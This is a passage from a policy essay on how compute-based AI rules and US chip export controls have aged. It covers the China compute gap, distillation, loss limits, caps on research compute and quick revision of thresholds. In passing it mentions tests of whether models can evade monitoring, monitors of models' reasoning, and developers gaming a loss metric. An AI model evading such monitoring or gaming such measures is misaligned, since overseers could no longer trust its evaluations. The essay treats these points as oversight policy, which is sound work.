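| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 again | Commercial and diplomatic pressure |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Commercial and diplomatic pressure |
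| May 2026 | Guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Loophole |
| November 2026 | Controls on Chinese use of overseas data centres | Loophole |

The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and data-exchange speed. Nvidia reduced only the data-exchange speed and sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800. Officials took a year to respond, dropping the data test in October 2023 and judging chips mainly on processing performance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, they also added 13 Chinese entities involved in chip development to a trade blacklist so that foundries would need a licence to supply them.

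Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory slightly faster. Training depends mostly on arithmetic. During inference, when a finished model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more. The new test therefore allowed a chip that was poor for training but very good for inference. This mattered little in 2023, but much more after OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 that a model could improve its answers by reasoning for longer.

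Seven months after o1, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. This is the only change on the list that looks like a response to a new way of getting capability from compute, but the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. Within three months, it decided to allow H20 sales again. Officials linked this decision to talks with China over rare earth minerals, and in August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the sales.

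Trump went further after meeting President Xi that autumn. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, even though that chip has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including sufficient supply in the United States and testing by an American third party. Chinese importers also had to vet their customers and keep blacklisted users from reaching the chips remotely, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

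No finding about efficiency seems to have prompted that decision. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If officials had concluded that each chip now yielded more capability, a policy of denial would have called for a tighter limit.

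The Diffusion Rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Exporters were due to comply with most of it by 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it considered too complicated and damaging to relations with friendly countries.

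The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad remained in force after the announcement, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but the announcement seems to have led some buyers and sellers to believe otherwise. Quartz (2026) describes the concern that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, the bureau issued guidance confirming the requirement, but the guidance did not make data centres switch off chips they already had. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* calls this "a pattern of leakage and patching".

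Chinese companies had used a larger gap since the first controls by renting computing power in foreign data centres, and the bureau did not act decisively against this until 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, CyberScoop, 2026) describes a 132-page rule that requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes data centres investigate who owns and controls their customers. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on serving Chinese clients with significant computing power from outside the United States without a licence. The bureau issued the rule without the usual period for public comment.

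The timing had little to do with technology. Huang had resigned days earlier amid allegations about his relationship with a Chinese business associate, whose company American officials were examining over chips that may have gone to China. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Diplomacy doesn't explain the timing either, since Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that Trump was about to meet Xi. A day after the new rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation there in the previous quarter.

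American officials have therefore revised chip policy often, but mostly because a company found a way around it or a president wanted a deal. The growth of inference did change which chips were worth controlling, but officials acted on that for only three months. The government also seems to have dropped the complicated Diffusion Rule prematurely. The rule had not yet come fully into force, nothing was ready to replace it, and 18 months later the government brought back licensing for some of the same countries.

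### Compute shortages in China

Chinese executives say the controls hurt. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors on 18 November that reduced access to computing power could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." A day later, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Companies seldom volunteer bad news on an earnings call, so these statements deserve some weight. Kok and colleagues also report that DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips, because SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity.

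Physical evidence supports them. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units at one of China's largest AI data centres. From the heat these units could remove, they estimated the site's electricity supply and number of chips. They put its compute at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute, and would still have eight times as much if the top of the range were correct.

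The shortage should last for some time if China has to rely on its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia, partly because export controls limit its access to manufacturing technology. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s.

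Rented compute made up for much of this. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. They also cite a projection, made before the November rule, that this capacity would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The projected capacity for 2026 exceeds that of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March, so closing this loophole could matter more than several earlier controls on particular chips.

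Some of China's chip shortage is its own choice. The government has urged companies to buy domestic chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips would have provided more than seven times the compute at Horinger. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who think the latest US restrictions will reduce access in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip industry. Shortages have not stopped companies from expanding, either. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba raised its capital spending by 60% in a year and had launched a new flagship model that same week.

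### The gap between Chinese and American models

Despite having far fewer chips, Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of many tests. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind at its release. A month later, on 3 December 2026, it was the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

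Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. For hacking skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, a result that Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on its own hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

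The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may have trained some open models on material that resembles the public questions. All these estimates omit models that American companies have not released, so the gap between the best systems on each side is probably larger.

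Even the longer estimates of China's lag are shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calculate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven. With a sevenfold disadvantage, the formula for a follower's delay, L = ln R ÷ ln g, gives a lag of 21 months if efficiency triples every year and ten months if it grows tenfold. A lag of four months would require efficiency to grow more than 300-fold a year, while the highest published estimate is 60. Counting rented chips as Chinese lowers the ratio to about five, but a four-month lag would still require growth well above that estimate.

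National chip totals are a crude guide, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing laboratories. As Harithas argued, China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. Compute is also not enough by itself. Amazon faces no export controls, yet Raschka puts its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. The leading American laboratories do not release the weights of their best models, so this comparison is better evidence about Amazon than about the United States.

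The November rule should provide a better test. If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, their delay would grow under the formula by about four months at a threefold rate of efficiency growth and two months at tenfold. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Moonshot is especially exposed, and an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects start-ups like it to have to rent from larger Chinese rivals.

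### Distillation as another explanation

Chinese developers may also be close behind because they distil American models, which spares them much of the trial and error of finding good answers themselves. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, names distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as the three American sources of Chinese progress.

DeepSeek has shown how little data distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can take. When it released R1, it also used about 800,000 of R1's answers to train several much smaller models, one of which beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a number of tests. V3 had learned to reason partly from an earlier model in the R1 series. Nobody objected in either case because DeepSeek was using its own models' answers.

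OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. Those exchanges could be useful if DeepSeek chose the questions well, but they cannot account for a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

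On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. That is true of the method, but it does not address the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason for the narrow gap between American and Chinese AI. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several reasons.

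The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation explains why a follower can reproduce a new skill within months, and perhaps why Chinese models do worse on private tests, but it does not explain the pretraining savings that DeepSeek described in detail and others could check. American officials and companies also have an interest in blaming copying, because that would mean the chip controls were sound and somebody else broke the rules.

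If distillation is the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models is narrow, the gap is weak evidence of Chinese efficiency, and the remedy is for American companies to control who uses their models. If the main reason is that Chinese engineers are good at using scarce chips, blocking their accounts will achieve much less. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that in November the U.S. government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips just as American companies were clamping down on distillation. If Chinese models now fall behind, it will be harder to tell which measure was responsible.

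### National plans

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, six months after R1 was released. The plan recommends more than 90 actions, and much of it concerns compute. It calls on the government to speed up permits for data centres, expand the electricity grid, sell complete packages of American chips and software to allies, and explore ways to verify the location of exported chips. It also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which works against the chip controls.

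The plan calls for defence and intelligence agencies to keep comparing how widely the United States and its rivals use AI for national security, and to adapt their own programmes accordingly. This procedure for revision concerns adoption, and there is no similar review of whether a given number of chips still provides the advantage that officials expect.

In January 2026, the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy, with seven leading projects and a board that can waive rules. The department promises heavy investment in compute, from data centres to equipment in the field, but puts more emphasis on speed of adoption. It aims to give the armed forces new models within 30 days of their public release. A force that met this target would benefit quickly from any efficiency gain that reached a commercial model. The strategy has no comparable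 procedure for changing how much compute the department buys or what kind, although a shift from training to inference would affect both.

China's plans rely on compute too, but its government has had to plan for the possibility that foreign chips might stop arriving. In October 2023, ministries set a target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity by 2025, or 3 × 10^20 operations a second. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focused on use instead. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and treats computing power as a support alongside data, models and skilled workers. China also reviews its five-year plans at the halfway point, so officials have a regular chance to change direction. But Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s shows another settled belief, that dependence on American hardware is worse than a shortage.

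India reacted to DeepSeek faster than either, though it has no leading AI laboratory or large chip industry. In March 2024 its government had approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a five-year budget of about $1.25 billion, 44% of it for computing, and a plan to provide at least 10,000 chips. On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1 came out, the technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that India had secured almost 19,000 chips and would support its own foundation models. He pointed out that DeepSeek had needed only about 2,000 chips.

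That comparison counted the cluster used for V3's final run but left out the chips used for earlier research, so it made the task look easier than it was. The basic inference was still reasonable, because cheaper training does let a country with a modest budget build a useful national model. India later expanded its supply to about 38,000 chips, which companies and researchers can rent at a subsidised rate of less than a dollar an hour. Even if each chip equalled an H100, the total would be about 3% of the compute in Colossus 2.

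India's arrangement is easier to change than a national data centre programme, because the government subsidises chips that private companies own and can add more through new tenders. The government has used that flexibility to buy more compute, but has not published a test for deciding when the money would do more good elsewhere. India also depends on US decisions. The Diffusion Rule would have capped its imports of advanced chips, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

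## Ways to keep compute rules up to date, and their costs

Neither the American state laws nor the national AI plans contain a test for deciding when a given amount of compute no longer produces the level of capability it used to. Companies, researchers and legislators have proposed remedies, some of which would move the compute threshold while others would replace it with a different measurement.

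### A threshold that falls on a schedule

The least disruptive reform is to keep measuring training compute but lower the threshold every year by an assumed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a threshold that starts at C₀ becomes, after t years:

C = C₀ ÷ g^t

Biden's order set its threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, 38 months (3.17 years) before December 2026. If efficiency tripled every year, g^t is about 32 and the threshold should now be about 3 × 10^24. If efficiency grew tenfold every year, g^t is nearly 1,500 and it should be about 7 × 10^22. The table also includes a lower and a higher published rate. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million.

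| Efficiency growth | Threshold in December 2026 | Cost of a run that size | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold a year | 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | The EU's present threshold |
| 3-fold a year | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 million | Roughly what DeepSeek's V3 took |
| 10-fold a year | 7 × 10^22 FLOP | $50,000 | About a fifth of what GPT-3 took in 2020 |
| 60-fold a year | 2 × 10^20 FLOP | $160 | One A100 chip running for nine days |

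How fast the threshold falls determines whether the law applies only to companies that can spend millions on one training run or to anybody with a good server. At a threefold rate, V3 is a borderline case, because some estimates of its compute are above the threshold and others are below it. At a tenfold rate, the law would cover a student who repeated GPT-3's training with 2020 methods, although the resulting model would be far weaker than anything the drafters worried about. This is because a falling threshold is based on the assumption that everybody uses the newest methods. For a $50,000 project, even a modest set of safety tests could cost more than the training.

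Nobody knows how many small developers the tenfold line would bring under the rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) bases its forecasts on Epoch AI's dataset of over 450 notable models. To be included, a model must meet a criterion such as 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. Most $50,000 runs would meet neither, so a legislature that chose the tenfold rate could not rely on the dataset to identify the developers it was regulating.

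A legislature that had consulted the research in 2024 would probably have chosen a low rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. If the law had used that rate, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^24.

A schedule for lowering the threshold can account for steady progress but not for a jump, such as the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models. After that jump, the threshold would stay about ten times too high until somebody intervened, even if the schedule kept pace with ordinary progress. However, a schedule costs the government almost nothing to run, because it needs no agency or annual vote.

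Officials can also update a threshold by changing what counts towards it. The EU's AI Act already counts compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses in the technical work leading up to the final system, including work that was not strictly necessary to produce it. If a company distilled a small model from its own large one, the small model's total would then include the compute used to develop the large one. This would address distillation within one company, but it would require much more record-keeping and would not address a new algorithm that reduces the compute needed for the whole project.

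### A lower threshold for large developers only

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that applies only to developers with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator and protect their systems against theft. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Because research spending alone can meet the financial test, the rule could cover a well-funded laboratory with no products.

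The size test makes it much easier to choose a rate. A university that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have no obligations, so legislators could lower the threshold again without worrying about students and start-ups. The main drawback of setting it too low would be paperwork on large companies' minor models.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American one, which offsets about two years of efficiency gains at threefold a year, or one year at tenfold. More than three years have passed since Biden's order, so at either rate 10^25 is now too high if the aim is to keep covering whatever 10^26 FLOP could produce in 2023. The proposal makes more sense as a way to cover the leading companies' current models, some of which took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

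A rule that exempts small developers would fail if one of them reached a dangerous capability with little compute. DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the compute that Anthropic's threshold requires, so it would have been exempt whatever DeepSeek's size. The largest companies will usually reach dangerous capabilities first, which is a good reason to start with them, but the exemption for small developers becomes harder to defend as a capability takes less compute to reach.

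### Rules that attach to companies

A legislature could drop the model threshold and regulate a company as a whole. An efficiency gain inside the company would then not change its duties. The law would cover all its models, including small ones and those used only internally, and regulators would not need to know how much compute each one took.

The money tests in such rules also have problems. FindLaw describes a federal "kill switch" bill for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue or with models that use $100 million worth of computing power. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar, it buys 2.8 × 10^26. The computing-power test therefore gets looser as hardware improves, while better algorithms call for a tighter one. Revenue is steadier, but a test like Anthropic's, which uses AI-related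 revenue, is easier to apply to a company that sells only AI than to Google, which uses AI throughout its search and advertising business.

Rules based on company size also miss newcomers. A start-up with an unusually good method may have little revenue for years, and it may publish its model's parameters before the rules cover it. A government that relies on company size needs another way to notice such a developer.

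### Capability tests as a second stage

A capability test measures what a finished model can do, so it doesn't matter whether the ability came from more compute, a better algorithm, reinforcement learning or distillation. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials in which novices simulate the main steps in an attack, with and without a model's help. Testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. This measures the danger much more directly than a FLOP count does, but it takes volunteers, specialists and time, and nobody can do it until the model exists.

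Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to test, so an efficient model below the threshold would not be tested. The state could catch more of these models by requiring each large developer to test its most capable model, regardless of how much compute it took to train, and keeping a compute threshold for everybody else.

Tests go out of date too. A test that all new models pass can no longer distinguish between them, so evaluators have to keep writing harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

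The evaluators also need access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. A regulator relying on a published assessment would therefore have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

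Public evaluators with legal powers might do better. A bill described by the office of Rep. Whitesides, a California congressman, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems do AI research. The center could request companies' internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not to cross a limit until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the systems that now monitor a model's written reasoning. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps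 falling at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, which leaves little time to agree on a limit in that range.

One clear advantage of limiting loss rather than FLOP is that a breakthrough in pretraining efficiency does not make the limit out of date. Loss measures the result of pretraining, whatever methods and hardware produced it. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, thought loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

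Kaplan replied with three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out. First, a limit on loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, and would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Second, it might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous route. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Third, a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Every measure in this debate is open to some similar kind of manipulation.

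Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much the first objection matters. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same loss. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is. A limit would also give the companies a strong reason to improve everything except pretraining, and doing so would make the slowdown smaller.

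In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that nobody was yet using. If efficiency tripled every year and the limit lasted 18 months, these methods would offer a fivefold gain by the time it ended. Lifting the limit, or a leak of the methods, would then cause an efficiency shock. They still support the idea because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time, and companies could add further limits later.

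Comparing loss across companies' models is a smaller problem. Loss is an average per token, and Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out. If two models each have a total loss of 900 on a passage, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90 and the one that divides it into 1,200 scores 0.75, although they predict the passage equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test documents. The third party would also have to average loss over characters instead of tokens.

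Somebody independent would have to run the system. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI has named no outside verifier. Kaplan would place evaluators inside the companies. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), he would also track loss along with a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. His version would be less vulnerable to a single change in training methods, but it would need much more staff and access than a limit on one number.

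### Limits on the share of compute spent on AI research

A different approach is to regulate how a company divides its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not making AI more capable. An outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a limit reduces the share of a company's compute used for capability research from 66% to 20%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers.

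Classification is the hard part, because an experiment meant to make a model safer may also make it more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will be exact, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. If the categories are too hard to apply, they would drop some exemptions, including the one for narrow safety work, even though that would discourage research the limit is supposed to encourage. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

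A limit on the share of a company's compute used for research avoids one defect of a FLOP threshold, because 20% means the same thing however much compute a training run needs. But as methods improve, the company can make more progress with that 20%. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. If better methods help experiments as much as they help training, they would make up for that cut in 13 months if efficiency grows threefold a year, or in about six months if it grows tenfold. A company that also bought more chips would recover sooner. The limit would therefore have to fall regularly to keep the same effect.

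The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill that Attorney General Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December, would require quarterly reviews of two limits on AI development. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of compute that companies can spend on AI systems that build more capable successors, and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would conduct the reviews, and independent evaluators would verify monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the limits "speed limits", while KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider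 package would temporarily ban self-improving AI.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. If the state ranks companies by results, the bill could cover a developer that caught up using few chips, whereas a FLOP threshold might miss it. But the sixth-fastest laboratory would be free to continue, as would companies outside California's jurisdiction.

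The cost of the evaluators is still undecided. Companies would lose research time, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects them to keep using their chips, either to run existing models for paying customers or to do safety research. Some of the bookkeeping already exists, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a voluntary snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

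### Legal certainty and quick revision

Two bills differ widely on who should be able to change a rule. The federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers models above 10^26 operations. It would let the secretary of energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The California bill would let an agency change its limits four times a year.

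Developers have good reason to want stable thresholds, because a company may plan a large training run months ahead and needs to know before it starts which duties will apply. If the threshold changed halfway through, a run that began below it could finish above it. The state can easily avoid this by applying each new threshold only to runs that begin after a notice period. With six months' notice, a threshold would be out of date by a factor of 1.7 at threefold annual growth and 3.2 at tenfold. A threshold left unchanged since October 2023 is out of date by a factor of 32 at the lower rate and nearly 1,500 at the higher.

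Quick revision also moves power from elected legislators to officials. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. If a company that crosses a threshold only has to notify the state and share its test results, a mistaken revision does little damage. An agency that can limit a company's research or shut down its model needs tighter bounds and a duty to publish its reasons.

A falling schedule is a compromise, because companies can read the future thresholds in the statute. Legislators could choose a cautious rate, perhaps threefold, and let the agency make one extra cut when it can show that a new method has produced a jump in efficiency. They would probably need to add a size test, since a few such cuts would lower the threshold to an amount of compute a university can afford.

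Any replacement for FLOP could become outdated too. Counting FLOP made sense when pretraining took nearly all the compute, but reasoning models weakened the case for it within about a year of Biden's order. Regulators who switched from FLOP to loss in 2024 would have done so just before loss stopped tracking OpenAI's progress. Limits on research compute require regulators to distinguish research from ordinary use, and Dean and Larsen already need a separate category for customers' conversations that companies later train on.

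Replacing compute with loss in the rules would be premature, because outsiders have been able to examine loss only since November. Legislators could require the largest developers to report training compute, loss, capability scores and research spending confidentially, but attach duties to only one or two of these measures. Companies would object to sharing commercially valuable figures, and the state would have to keep those figures secure. But if officials had been receiving these reports when o1 came out, they would have seen immediately that loss and capability were diverging.

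## Whether the comparison with military doctrine holds

A quarterly review or a falling threshold helps only if officials act on what they learn. Scholars of military innovation disagree about when organisations do this, and AI policy has been through enough shocks and revisions to test each of their theories.

### Political pressure on chip policy

Posen expected an organisation to revise its doctrine when a failure or a growing threat brings in political leaders from outside. The November 2026 rule on rented chips fits this pattern well. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note by the China research firm Rhodium Group, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. The Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, had been slow to act. Rhodium cites reports that the department paused an investigation of Megaspeed,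 a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. The department then took months to blacklist the company, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Tech Policy Press had already described cloud rental as a legal way for Chinese companies to use chips they could not import. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive made this loophole politically damaging to ignore. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) used the scandal to accuse Washington of protecting loopholes that China exploits. An outside shock, the Hugging Face break-in, also prompted California to review its incident rules.

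A similar event may have contributed to an earlier revision. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with an advanced chip, which alarmed people who work on American national security, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The bureau tightened its AI chip rules seven weeks later. But officials had noticed the flaw in those rules almost a year before, so the phone can at most have sped up the change.

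Posen's theory is less good at explaining why leaders intervene. He expected them to respond to a rival's growing strength, but President Trump also intervened to loosen the controls. Phenomenal World (2025) credits Jensen Huang's personal lobbying with persuading him to drop the ban on H20 sales. When leaders did tighten the rules, they were mostly reacting to chips leaking into China. In late November 2026, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett promised stricter controls if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Days later, senators pressed Huang on how many of his company's chips may have got there, and how (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Outside pressure explains when American officials revised the rules, but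 it has not made them reconsider how much capability each chip now provides.

### Training compute as a measure of effectiveness

Rosen would ask whether training compute still tracks what governments care about. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that compute is a poor long-term measure because it is a cost that developers would try to cut even without a law. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the grounds that GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal capabilities and took similar amounts of compute. That defence was fair while developers trained their models in much the same way, but reasoning models weakened it. Compute therefore seems to have been a reasonable measure that got worse.

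Chip policy has a different indicator, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Rhodium Group estimates this ratio under two policies. If Washington let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to 3 or 5 by 2030. If it enforced the controls strictly and stopped H200 sales, the ratio would reach 12 in 2027 and either 5 or 17 by 2030, depending on how many chips China could make for itself.

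The ratio matters to Washington mainly because it delays China, and the length of the delay depends on how fast efficiency improves. The lag in years is L = ln R ÷ ln g, where R is the ratio and g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If efficiency triples every year, a seventeenfold gap puts China 31 months behind and a threefold gap puts it 12 months behind. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the delays are 15 months and 6. An official who watched only the ratio would miss that the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the United States shrinks from 19 months at the lower rate to nine at the higher. China's actual lag has also been shorter than the formula predicts, which is a good reason to measure it directly.

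Rosen would also look at whether staff who challenge the usual measure get promoted. Little is public about careers at the Bureau of Industry and Security or the EU's AI Office. The reported pressure on the bureau's staff to approve H200 sales faster suggests that objecting would not have helped anyone's career, but this is one episode. Better evidence comes from the US Army, whose AI-trained officers have done badly in promotion. In December 2025 the army created a formal career track for them, according to the Modern War Institute. Rosen would approve, but it will be years before anyone knows whether these officers reach senior rank.

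The armed forces also have trouble choosing what to measure. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) criticises American procurement for judging AI weapons by accuracy and reliability while neglecting the cost of each result and the time needed to field an improvement. The Department of War now wants to measure "cycle time and adoption rates". These measures could also mislead, since a unit can install a new model within 30 days and get nothing useful from it.

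### Beliefs and interests that favour compute

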